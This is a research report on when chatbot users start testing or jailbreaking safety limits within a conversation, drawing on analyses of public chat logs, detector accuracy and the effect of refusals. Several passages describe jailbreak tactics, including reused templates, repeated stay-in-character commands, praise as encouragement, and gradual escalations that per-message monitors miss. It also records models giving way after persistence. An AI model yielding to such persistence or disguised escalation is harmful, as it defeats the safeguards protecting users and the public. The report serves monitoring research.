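# How user boundary-testing evolves over the course of a conversation

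## What counts as testing a limit, and how to measure it turn by turn

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse some requests, and often add a separate monitor that scans messages for signs of misuse. Most users never try to get past these limits. Some run into one by accident while asking for something they need. Others set out from their first message to see what the chatbot will refuse, and some begin with an ordinary request and start pushing later.

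The timing of limit-testing matters because close monitoring costs money and produces false positives, where a monitor flags sincere messages or conversations as harmful. If people usually began testing limits at the third or fourth message, a company could concentrate its safeguards there and disturb everyone else less. But if most people who test limits do so from the start, a monitor that looks for a change in behaviour halfway through will miss most of them. Finding out which is true requires tracking what each person does over a conversation, which is harder than it looks.

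### Terms

In this report, a turn is one user message and the reply that follows it, and turn 1 opens the conversation. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of whether users keep writing after a refusal, numbers every message separately, so its "turn 3" is the user's second message, which is part of turn 2 here.

A conversation is one thread of turns that the model can see as context. A session is one person's continuous period of activity and may span several conversations. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied how people revise story requests in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They linked each revised prompt to the most similar earlier version, and 94.2% of those earlier versions came from a different conversation. The figure leaves out short follow-ups within a thread ("make it about a cat"), so it overstates how often people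 start a new conversation to revise a request. Still, if people treat refused requests the same way, a message at turn 1 may be somebody's fifth attempt, and counting turns by conversation will place the start of their probing too early.

Probing means sending messages to find out what a model will refuse or to get past its refusals, whatever the motive. Red-teaming is deliberate probing, by people or programs, to find a model's weaknesses. Sincere use means asking for something because one wants the answer, and it includes sensitive requests with a legitimate purpose, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. A person can do both at once by disguising a request to get a refused answer they sincerely want.

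Some datasets use "jailbreak" for any attempt to get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and others use it only for successful attempts (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026). *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) defines a jailbreak by its outcome, as any conversation that produces harmful content "regardless of user intent", because intent is difficult to measure.

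### Why people probe

The best available count of motives comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. About a quarter (231) had tried at least once to get something the chatbot had refused to give. Of the whole sample, 14.2% had done so to explore the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries, 13.4% for entertainment and 13.2% because they wanted the information; some gave more than one reason. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

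The survey included this question only for people a chatbot had already refused, so it misses anyone whose prepared jailbreak worked the first time. It also did not offer malice as a reason. Interviews reveal little about malice either. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and mostly shared the results openly. The interviewees cited curiosity, fun and worry about what the models might do, and some mentioned pay or attention online. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would have confessed to a crime.

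One of those interviewees described getting trapped for an hour or two in an experiment they had not really meant to start. They began probing without clearly deciding to, which fits the researchers' remark that the line between intended and adversarial use is often unclear.

Frustration is another motive. For *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) read several hundred conversations containing abusive or sexual material and found that some users turned hostile, commonly because the model had refused their requests. An angry user may go on to look for a way around the refusal, though an insult alone doesn't count as a probe.

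These motives should produce different timing. A curious or malicious person can arrive with a plan and probe at turn 1. A person frustrated by a reply cannot start probing before turn 2, unless they open a new conversation to do it. Averaging over all users would blend the two patterns.

### Reading intent from text

A log records what a person typed but not why. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) illustrates this by pairing the same question with a harmless and a malicious scenario. In one example, a camper who wants to learn survival skills asks how to light a fire without matches, a question that someone planning arson could ask in the same words.

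Later turns do not necessarily show whether a user is testing a limit. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations in which a user with a harmless purpose opens with a question that looks harmful and then explains. At turn 1, the 14 models met between 10.5% and 37.6% of the user's actual need, compared with 25.1% to 72.1% when the user stated the purpose at the outset. A sincere user therefore has good reason to try again with more context, but so does a prober who has invented the context, and the two look much the same in a log.

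Researchers cannot observe intent, so they use stand-ins. A common one is a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that a classifier gives a message based on how abusive, sexual or violent it seems. Schneider and colleagues read 500 conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had given at least one score of 0.25 or more, and disagreed with the tool in 8% of them. It had flagged a programmer's question about removing "children", which in web programming are nested elements of a page. It had also given a score of 0 to a request for a sexual story about a child. The 8% is a poor guide to how many harmful messages the tool misses overall, because the researchers read only conversations it had scored highly.

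The score can also drop after turn 1 when the user still wants the same thing, and this weakness matters more for timing. Schneider and colleagues noticed that a user who has asked for toxic content may follow up with only "Tell me more", which is harmless when read alone.

Creo and colleagues used toxicity scores to label jailbreaks. If the user's messages scored above 0.5 and the model's did not, they recorded an unsuccessful jailbreak, and if both did, a successful one. Among 2.2 million conversations, they counted 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks and 36,288 successful ones. This rule counts swearing at a chatbot over broken code as an attempted jailbreak, and it probably treats a polite request for dangerous instructions as normal. Labelling conversations by their source would not work either. When Creo and colleagues read a sample from red-teaming events and a chat-sharing site, most of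 the conversations were not jailbreak attempts, and many were general knowledge questions.

The choice of stand-in can change a study's conclusions. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) compared two of them on the same 1.5 million user messages. One was a list of word patterns for insults, threats, stock jailbreak phrases and similar language aimed at the chatbot. The other was the moderation tool's labels for harassment and hate. Their agreement was 0.12 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy also varied within the word list. In a sample check, 82.4% of the matches for jailbreak phrases were genuine, compared with 30.0% for insults and 11.5% for profanity. Jailbreak phrases peak at turn 1, while insults build up later, so a researcher who equated probing with hostility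 would conclude that it starts late, and one who searched for jailbreak phrases would conclude that it starts early.

Refusals could also be used to label user testing, but they record the model's behavior rather than the user's. Some refusals concern ethics and others do not, and Pasch (2025) trained a classifier to tell them apart in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Refusals also depend partly on chance, since the same model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Even identifying a refusal can be difficult. The two automatic judges that Kireyev used agreed on 89% of first replies.

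Many recent studies use a second language model, a "model judge", for labelling. These judges can err in either direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), which compared a judge with humans on 500 replies, the judge called 43 of 314 safe replies unsafe and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. All 43 wrongly flagged replies opened with a refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, could under-report successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold. Performance also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges handle explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

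Judging a user's purpose is harder than judging replies, and people disagree about it. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used 609 Korean dialogues that users had posted online themselves, which human annotators sorted by what the user was testing, if anything. Agreement between the annotators was 0.60 (kappa), even though the posts' titles often revealed the purpose. The study excluded another 30 dialogues because the annotators never agreed on them. GPT-4 matched the human label for purpose in only 38% of cases, and it tended to mistake casual conversation for testing. Newer models may well do better, but they still have no agreed answer to match when humans disagree.

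### Three quantities

Suppose that perfect labels existed. There would still be three different things to measure, and much of the evidence mixes them up.

The onset rate is the chance that a user who has not yet probed starts to do so at a given turn. If T is the turn at which a person first probes, the onset rate at turn t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

calculated among people who are still in the conversation at turn t. Statisticians call this a hazard rate, and use the same quantity for the risk that a patient dies in a given year after surviving the years before it. The onset rate is what a company would need to know before concentrating safeguards at the point where people change.

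The probing share is the fraction of user messages at a given turn that are probing. It is much easier to calculate, since it doesn't require knowing what each person did earlier.

The failure rate is the chance that the model gives an unsafe reply to a harmful request at a given turn. Unlike the onset rate and the probing share, which describe users, it describes the model. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the hazard formula to models to measure how likely an attack strategy is to succeed given that all earlier ones failed. This is close to the failure rate, but the failure rate also counts requests made after the model has already given an unsafe reply.

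The number of unsafe replies at each turn depends on both how many users are probing and how often the model fails when they do. If all harmful requests come from probers, the proportion of replies that are unsafe equals the share of users who are probing multiplied by the model's failure rate. With a hypothetical share of 10% and failure rate of 5%, 0.5% of replies are unsafe. If that figure doubles by turn 5, the share of remaining users who are probing may have doubled, or the model may have become twice as likely to fail, and the count alone cannot distinguish the two.

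### How the average can move when nobody changes

The probing share does not determine the onset rate. The share of messages that are probing can be higher at turn 5 than at turn 1 even if no one has switched to probing, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 900 users never probe and 100 probe at every turn, so the onset rate after turn 1 is zero. After each turn, a non-prober continues with probability 0.5 and a prober with probability 0.8. At turn 3, 900 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 225 non-probers and 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 probers remain, so the probing share has risen from 10% to 22%. By turn 5 it is 42%.

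If the probers instead give up easily, continuing with probability 0.3, only 9 of them remain at turn 3, and the share falls to about 4%. The last column of the table adds a real change to this second case. At each turn from turn 2 on, 2% of the remaining ordinary users start to probe and then behave like the other probers.

| Turn | Probers continue with 0.8, nobody switches | Probers continue with 0.3, nobody switches | Probers continue with 0.3, 2% of ordinary users switch per turn |
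|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 42.1% | 1.4% | 5.7% |

The share quadruples where no one changes, and falls where people switch at every turn. This is a composition effect, a change in an average across turns that occurs because the mix of people still in the conversation changes. In the first two columns, the ratio of probers to ordinary users starts at 1 to 9, and each turn multiplies it by the ratio of their continuation probabilities, which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in the first column and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in the second.

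This problem is an old one in the study of populations. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes an imaginary species in which fat animals die sooner than lean ones, so the average weight of the survivors can stay level even though every animal is gaining weight. The last column of the table shows the same effect. Users who probe more leave the chat sooner, so the average amount of probing among those who remain can stay level even though each user is probing more.

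Schneider and colleagues thought that later turns in their data from real conversations were less toxic partly because users had left after the model refused their requests. Whether refused users leave or persist also seems to differ between models and user populations, so the resulting bias has no fixed direction and researchers can't simply subtract it.

Comparing turns only within conversations long enough to include all of them partly solves this problem. Zeng and colleagues did this with conversations of at least twelve turns. Any trend within this fixed group must come from changes in behaviour or in how well the stand-in measure detects it. But the group is unusual, and if starting to probe makes people stay longer, it will overrepresent people who started probing, and its trend will not describe the far more numerous short conversations.

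### What direct measurement would require

Measuring onset directly would require records of the same users over time, with their intent labelled at every turn. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public log that Zeng and colleagues analysed, has no user identifier. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, but Deshmukh and colleagues found that these don't reliably identify users, probably because one person may connect from several networks.

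Even a correctly measured onset rate can mislead. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time. This could happen even if each person's risk stayed constant, because high-risk people would reoffend early and leave mostly low-risk people among those who have not yet reoffended. Similarly, an onset rate that falls from turn 2 to turn 10 might mean that people settle into sincere use, or only that those inclined to probe have already started. Following each person across several conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

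A suitable statistical method already exists. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to study when AI agents first abandon a cooperative choice. For chatbot users, each person would have one row of data per turn until they first probe. People who never probe would have rows until their record ends (right-censoring). A logistic regression on these rows would then estimate the rate of first probes at each turn, and could include whether the previous reply was a refusal.

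Labels are harder to get. Users know their own intent best, but asking them after every message would probably change how they behave, and a questionnaire afterwards relies on them remembering accurately and answering honestly. The study would also need to record why people left, because standard methods assume that those who leave at a given turn were just as likely to start probing as those who stay. That assumption may well fail for people who close the window right after a refusal.

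## Public chat logs: where in a conversation harmful requests appear

Two research teams traced harmful text turn by turn through the same public log of a million conversations from 2023, and both found it most common at turn 1. Published figures from the log also imply that most conversations containing a flagged message had one at the start. It is less clear that this holds for chatbot users in general, because many people in the log had come to test models. Detectors that score one message at a time can also miss a probe that builds up gradually.

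### Who the logs cover

Both teams used LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. Most of its users were visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where they could chat with one model or compare two side by side. The service was free, required no registration and drew visitors from 210,479 IP addresses, according to the dataset's paper, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Conversations averaged 2.0 turns. The paper describes most users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out and test the latest models. Much of the probing in the log may therefore come from people who visited the site to test models.

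OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 54,427 of the conversations, or about 5%. Of these, 33,968 were flagged for sexual content. Zheng and colleagues expected the true number of harmful conversations to be higher. They built a small test set from harmful messages that one version of the tool had missed, and the next version scored 0.36 on it, where 1 is perfect.

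WildChat, the other main log, comes from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to let researchers collect their conversations. Its first large release holds about a million conversations, averaging 2.5 turns each. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes it as closer to people's real needs than LMSYS-Chat-1M, with longer conversations and more complex tasks. It may still over-represent people who are testing the model's limits. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that jailbreak attempts are typically more common on public research platforms than on commercial ones because users are anonymous.

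A later release, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, so it reaches at least into 2025. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the non-toxic version has 3.20 million conversations, and another 1.54 million, about a third of the total, were left out as toxic. The share of users who probed may be different, because a few heavy users or scripts could account for many of the toxic conversations. Repeated queries are so common in the collection that a filter for recurring wording cut the English conversations from 1.02 million to 248,000.

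The non-toxic version of WildChat is of little use for studying when harmful requests appear. Its creators removed whole conversations, so it lacks those that turned harmful at turn 6 as well as those that began that way. Figures on conversation length based on this version omit the same conversations. *Search Arena* (2025) found slightly fewer multi-turn conversations in a sample of 100,000 from the non-toxic version than in its own collection, which came from a site where people compare chatbots that can search the web. Conversations with harmful requests may be longer or shorter than those in the sample.

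Toxicity rates also differ between platforms. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection method. The share of toxic conversations ranged from roughly 3–4% on Perplexity to 11–13% on Grok. People had chosen to share these conversations, so the rates may not match ordinary use on any of the platforms, but the threefold gap is a reason not to treat one platform's users as typical.

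The turn-by-turn results below are also dated because models have improved since. About half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model far weaker than those commonly used now. Creo and colleagues provide some evidence that users' behaviour was stable during that period. In WildChat, the toxicity and complexity of user messages changed little from month to month, while replies became less toxic in June 2023, which they attribute to model updates. But stability over some months in the early days of ChatGPT is weak evidence of how people approach the models of 2026.

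### What changes from turn to turn

Schneider and colleagues tried to remove script-generated conversations from the 777,000 English ones in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They dropped conversations whose opening message occurred more than three times or shared its first or last 25 characters with other opening messages. For the remaining 295,000, they compared the moderation tool's scores for sexual content, harassment and violence at each of the first ten turns.

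Toxicity scores were often high at the start of conversations, when users asked explicitly for toxic content, and often lower in later turns. The researchers attributed some of this decline to a composition effect, since users who were refused left the conversation. Roleplay had the highest scores.

Two of their other findings also point to turn 1, but partly because of how the researchers set up the analysis. When they read 500 conversations to see what had led to the most toxic message, toxicity with no prior cue came mostly from users' first messages, but a first message never has a prior cue. Users' toxicity scores also often made large jumps, commonly at the first message. The researchers had set the score before turn 1 to zero, so any toxic opening would register as a jump.

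Zeng and colleagues analysed all 777,453 English conversations without removing duplicates, using two detectors, their word list and the moderation tool's labels. The table gives the percentage of user messages that each detector flagged. The 0.77% figure is calculated from the 63% rise they report between turns 2 and 12.

| Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any match on the word list | 2.43% | 1.61% | not given |
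| Moderation labels for harassment or hate | 1.44% | 0.50% | not given |
| Jailbreak phrases, demands and false claims of authority | 1.14% | 0.53% | 0.74% |
| Insults, threats, profanity and identity hate | 0.84% | 0.77% | 1.25% |
| The same, only in conversations of 12 or more turns | not given | 0.53% | 1.25% |

The third row comes closest to measuring probing, and it halves after turn 1. Zeng and colleagues take this to mean that users open with a prepared jailbreak. That is plausible, but jailbreak phrases make up only about half of the matches in this row. Most of the rest are demands, and only 16.5% of those were genuine in a sample check. Many of the false matches were instructions to answer "yes or no" in a classification task, which people may well put in their first message. The jailbreak phrases alone might show a steeper or gentler drop.

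For harmful requests in general, the drop is much smaller, about a fifth. The moderation tool flagged 4.03% of first messages for any reason, including sexual content, and 3.25% of later ones. Unlike stock jailbreak phrases, requests for explicit stories and roleplay seem to continue through a conversation.

Comparing the last two rows of the table tests for the composition effect. The rows must be equal at turn 12, where they cover the same conversations. At turn 2, the rate was 0.77% in all conversations but 0.53% in those that later reached turn 12, so people who swore at or insulted the chatbot at turn 2 tended to leave early. Because they left, the rate across all conversations rose less than the rate among people who stayed, which more than doubled.

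This is good evidence that something changed within long conversations, but users may not have become angrier. Profanity is the largest category in these rows, and only about one match in nine was genuine hostility towards the chatbot. Many false matches came from erotica and roleplay, so the rise could partly reflect stories that became more explicit. Zeng and colleagues don't report checking for false matches among jailbreak phrases. The partial recovery in those phrases, from 0.53% to 0.74%, could come from users who had just started probing or from persistent probers who continued after other users left.

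### Where the first flag falls

A high rate of harmful messages at turn 1 does not mean that most probing starts there. Opening messages made up 52% of all 1,498,473 user messages in the English part of the log, because only 236,767 conversations, or 30%, had a second turn. Harmful messages scattered at random would therefore fall at turn 1 about half the time. Based on the moderation tool's actual rates, 57% of harmful messages fall at turn 1, which is not much higher.

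The position of the first flag in each conversation is more informative. Zeng and colleagues do not report it, but their figures give a range for how many conversations had a flag at turn 1. At least one of the two detectors flagged a user message in 6.82% of conversations. At turn 1, the moderation tool flagged 4.03% of messages and the word list matched 2.43%. The share of conversations with a flag at turn 1 is therefore between 4.03%, if the moderation tool flagged every message the word list matched, and 6.46%, if it flagged none of them. Over the whole log, the moderation tool flagged 38.6% of the word list's matches, and applying that overlap to turn 1 gives an estimate between these limits.

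| Overlap of the two detectors at turn 1 | Conversations flagged at turn 1 | As a share of all flagged conversations | First flags per 100 later messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.0% | 59% | 3.0 |
| Same as in the whole log | 5.5% | 81% | 1.4 |
| None | 6.5% | 95% | 0.4 |

Between 59% and 95% of flagged conversations, probably about 80%, had a flag at turn 1. This supports the claim that most probing starts at the beginning of the conversation, to the extent that flags indicate probing.

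The last column gives a rough onset rate, which is the number of conversations first flagged after turn 1 divided by the 721,020 later messages. In the middle estimate, 5.5 of every 100 opening messages were flagged, compared with 1.4 first flags per 100 later messages. The later rate is slightly too low because the 721,020 messages include some from users who had already been flagged. It is also an average over all later turns, so there could be a small peak at turn 2 or 3 that it doesn't show.

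Most people left after one message, which skews the 80% towards turn 1 but doesn't skew this comparison in the same way. However, the rate may be lower at later turns only because the people most inclined to probe had already started.

Flagged messages also tended to follow other flagged messages. In a statistical model that accounted for the chatbot's previous reply, the odds that a user's message matched the word list were 26.6 times higher when the user's previous message had matched too. For harassment and hate labels, the odds were 44.6 times higher. Much of the flagged text after turn 1 therefore continues what the user had already started.

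Repetition inflates the count at turn 1, though it is hard to say by how much. The word list matched 6,403 messages with jailbreak phrases, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts, and one widely copied template appeared 191 times. Some copies must come from different people who found the same text online, and others may come from one person pasting it into one model after another. Schneider and colleagues still found the early peak after removing most duplicates, so repetition can't explain all of it. But they measured average toxicity scores, not first flags, and recalculating the table without duplicates could lower the share for turn 1.

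Differences between models support the idea that many users arrived with a plan. Among the 24 models with enough data, Zeng and colleagues found that the rate of harassment and hate in first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%. Nothing the model said in that conversation can have provoked these messages, because they came first. After the first reply, rates varied much less, from 0.34% to 2.26%. The researchers conclude that models with little safety training attracted adversarial users.

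Counts from Zheng and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, fit this explanation. The moderation tool flagged user messages in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, which had no special safety measures, and in 3% of those with Llama-2-13B-chat, which did. But these counts include conversations flagged at any turn, so some of the gap could be because users kept going once Vicuna complied.

### Probing that looks harmless

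Detectors miss a good deal of probing, and they probably miss more of it after turn 1. The moderation tool scored each message in LMSYS-Chat-1M separately, without the surrounding conversation. Schneider and colleagues found that users' messages became shorter and simpler after the first. A short message that relies on earlier ones gives a detector little evidence of probing.

Jin and colleagues built a tool for finding jailbreaks in large chat logs and asked researchers to try it. One researcher looked at flagged GPT-4 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and opened one in which the user asked for sexual fiction at turn 2. The moderation tool flagged that message. It began to flag the model's replies at turn 6, but did not flag the user's message at that turn. In most of the similar conversations nearby, it flagged a larger share of replies than of user messages.

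Praise can also be part of a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues read messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had drawn positive feedback and found many cases where the user was trying to jailbreak the model and praised it as encouragement. A compliment would score close to zero for toxicity, so a plot of toxicity by turn would show the user becoming friendlier just as the attempt began to work.

Missing such follow-ups makes the probing share seem to fall faster than it does. It doesn't affect the estimate of when people start, as long as the detector caught their first probe. If someone makes a flagged request at turn 1 and then types "tell me more" five times, their first probe is still recorded at turn 1.

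The estimate of when probing begins is wrong when the first probe looks mild. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a user opened by asking the model to play a character, which scored 0.0. At turn 2 the user described the character as an arrogant young woman who enjoyed bullying. That message scored only 0.1, but the model's reply scored 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 on user messages would miss the turn at which this conversation changed. A log analysis based on single-message scores will therefore tend to undercount gradual approaches, which a company watching for mid-conversation change would most want to catch.

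How often the detectors missed such messages is unknown. In the only direct check by Zeng and colleagues, one of them read 29 user messages that neither detector had flagged and found that 4 contained hostile, coercive or explicit material of the kind they were looking for. At that rate, about 14%, missed messages would greatly outnumber the 5% that the detectors found. The uncertainty range is 5.5% to 30.6%, and all 29 messages came from one part of the log. Even so, the detectors may have found only a minority of the relevant messages, and the estimate that 80% of flagged conversations had a flag at turn 1 is based only on those. If most of the missed messages were first probes at later turns, the conclusion could reverse.

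Creo and colleagues provide indirect evidence against the idea that jailbreaks tend to come in later turns because people need several messages to work up to them. They compared jailbreak attempts, successful jailbreaks and normal conversations on twelve measures, such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. Of the 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences. The largest difference was in length, with successful jailbreaks somewhat longer than normal conversations.

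If real jailbreaks are no more elaborate than ordinary messages, people can try one immediately. But the comparison identifies jailbreaks with a crude toxicity threshold, which catches swearing and misses polite jailbreaks. The label also applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which turn contained the attempt, and any harmless messages around the attempt would make jailbreaks look more like ordinary messages. The researchers suspected that some harmless questions from red-teaming events were preparation for a later attempt.

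### Pushing back at later turns

Users respond differently to the chatbot as a conversation goes on, but much of the change is ordinary dissatisfaction. Liu and colleagues labelled whether each user message after the first in 108 conversations gave feedback on the previous reply. Feedback included praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and asking for missing information. The table shows how many of the labelled messages contained feedback.

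| Turn | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| 3 | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| 4 | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| 5 and later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These percentages are higher than they would be in typical conversations. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that selected them because they contained feedback. Of the 34 WildChat conversations, 30 reached turn 3, although the average conversation in that log has 2.5 turns. The upward trend in the LMSYS column may also be a composition effect, because satisfied users have less reason to stay until turn 5.

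Negative feedback was far more common than praise, and little of it seems to concern safety limits. In larger samples from both logs, Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the model's replies, and about as many came before negative feedback as before other messages. So a person who rephrases a request at turn 5 is usually trying to get a better answer. Probers also rephrase after a refusal, but a detector that treated rephrasing as a sign of probing would flag many sincere users.

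The researchers used their own manual labels for the analysis by turn because GPT-4o mini caught only 36% of the feedback in the same conversations, even with examples in its instructions. Newer models would probably do better, but older studies that labelled later turns automatically may be unreliable.

Some people persist until a model gives way. A researcher using the tool by Jin and colleagues searched WildChat for conversations that began with a refusal and later produced harmful output. The filter required a first reply of at most 512 characters that contained a word or phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot", and a later reply that the moderation tool had flagged. It found 503 conversations, about one in a thousand of the just over 500,000 in the version of WildChat used.

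In one of the 503 conversations, the user sent the same jailbreak text again at turn 2, when it worked, and once more at turn 11. In another, the user repeated a short command to stay in character whenever the model began to refuse.

The users in both examples were probing from turn 1, and the model's behaviour changed rather than theirs, so these conversations are not evidence that users turn to probing midway. The paper's description of the filter is awkwardly worded, but the filter seems to keep only conversations whose first message the moderation tool had flagged. It would exclude someone who asked a sincere question, was refused and only then looked for a way around the refusal. The figure of one in a thousand also doesn't measure how many refused users persist, because it leaves out everyone who tried again and failed. Kireyev's study of refusals, which draws on the same logs, is better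 suited to that question.

### Beyond a single conversation

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, an average of nearly five per address. Some conversations that open with a probe may therefore come from people who had already used the site sincerely and been refused. The log has no user identifiers, so no analysis of it can distinguish these people from those who first came to the site to probe.

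Better labels would help with the other main weakness. Some of this material has human labels, but often not where they are needed. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of real user messages that four researchers labelled for toxicity, covers only the first round of each conversation, so it can improve estimates for turn 1 but not for later turns.

*TRACE* (2026) has a more suitable scale because it rates the current turn in light of everything before it. One level is for sensitive but credibly benign requests. Another is for conversations that have taken a harmful direction although the latest message could still be answered safely, and a higher one is for disguised requests that would require a harmful answer. Rating a random sample of long conversations this way would show how often people move from the benign levels to the harmful ones, and at which turn. The sampling would have to select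 for length, since seven in ten English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M end after a single turn.

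## What people do after a chatbot refuses

A refusal is the most obvious event that could lead a sincere user to start testing a chatbot, because it leaves them without an answer and shows them where a limit is. Schneider and colleagues saw some users turn hostile after refusals. But users who are refused have usually asked for something riskier than users who get answers, so the two groups would probably behave differently whatever the chatbot did. Kireyev avoided this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' replies.

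### How the comparison works

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so whether it refuses can depend on chance. Ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same message, which asked for the synopsis of an episode based on the film *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. If chance alone decided which conversations got a refusal, any average difference in what users did next is an effect of the refusal.

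Kireyev applied this idea to LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, using a model to label the first reply of each conversation as a refusal or not. The study then measured whether the user sent another message in the same conversation (the study's "turn 3"), counting even an empty one. The analysis covered only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, where refusals are concentrated.

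Near-identical pairs can be scarce. Vicuna-13B refused 537 of these opening messages, but matching on both wording and moderation score produced only 61 pairs. The main estimate therefore uses all the conversations and relies on statistical models to compare like with like:

effect = (1/N) × [ Σ over refused conversations of (Y − m) − Σ over answered conversations of w(Y − m) ]

Here N is the number of refusals, and Y is 1 if the user continued and 0 if not. The term m is the predicted chance that the user would continue after an answer, given the wording and moderation score of the first message. In one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, m was 0.29 and the user left, so that conversation contributed −0.29 to the first sum. The second sum uses conversations in which the model answered to correct for errors in the predictions. It weights each one by w = e/(1 − e), where e is the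 estimated chance of a refusal, so requests that the model was likely to refuse count most.

The main assumption is that users who open with similar wording and similar moderation scores would be equally likely to continue if they got the same kind of reply. This would fail if, for example, the model reacted to signs of a jailbreak that the measure of wording missed, and jailbreak users were also more persistent. In six of the 13 groups with precise estimates, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. In the other groups, a weaker factor could overturn it.

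The method also works poorly for requests that a model almost always refuses, because there are few answered versions to compare them with. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of the risky opening messages, and the estimate for that model was too imprecise to include. The results are therefore better evidence about borderline requests than about openly dangerous ones. They also cover only refusals of the opening message, and a refusal after ten friendly exchanges could have a different effect.

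### How many people continue

Each group in the table is one model with one set of conversations. Two of the sets come from WildChat, a sample of general traffic and a larger one chosen for its risky opening messages. In seven of the 13 groups, a refusal made the user about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The first two columns of figures are calculated from Kireyev's reported thresholds for how much mislabelling would cancel each estimate.

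| Group | Would have continued after an answer | Continued after the refusal | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 34% | 17% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 28% | 14% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33B | 30% | 18% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 31% | 21% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18% | 10% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
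| Vicuna-13B | 30% | 22% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, risky sample | 10% | 7% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o mini, risky sample | 15% | 10% | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13B | 11% | 8% | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o mini, general traffic | 3% | 2% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky sample | 2% | 1% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Llama-13B without chat training | 7% | 7% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
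| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky sample | 25% | 33% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

With the original GPT-4, a refusal roughly halved the number of people who carried on. GPT-4.1 mini showed no such effect, but fewer than 2% of its users carried on whether or not it refused. With so few people continuing, its results provide little evidence about whether people tolerate refusals.

The effect seems to shrink across the three GPT-4 versions, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure. The intervals for GPT-4o's two samples also overlap. People in the risky sample were less likely to continue in the first place, which explains part of the gap between the two.

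Adjusting for the prompt changes the results a great deal for some models. Users whom Koala-13B refused were 21 points less likely to continue than others, but the adjusted difference is only 3 points, so most of the raw gap came from what people had asked for. The choice of refusal judge affects the results less. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with a different judge, six of the seven clear effects remained clear, and only Vicuna-13B's became indistinguishable from zero.

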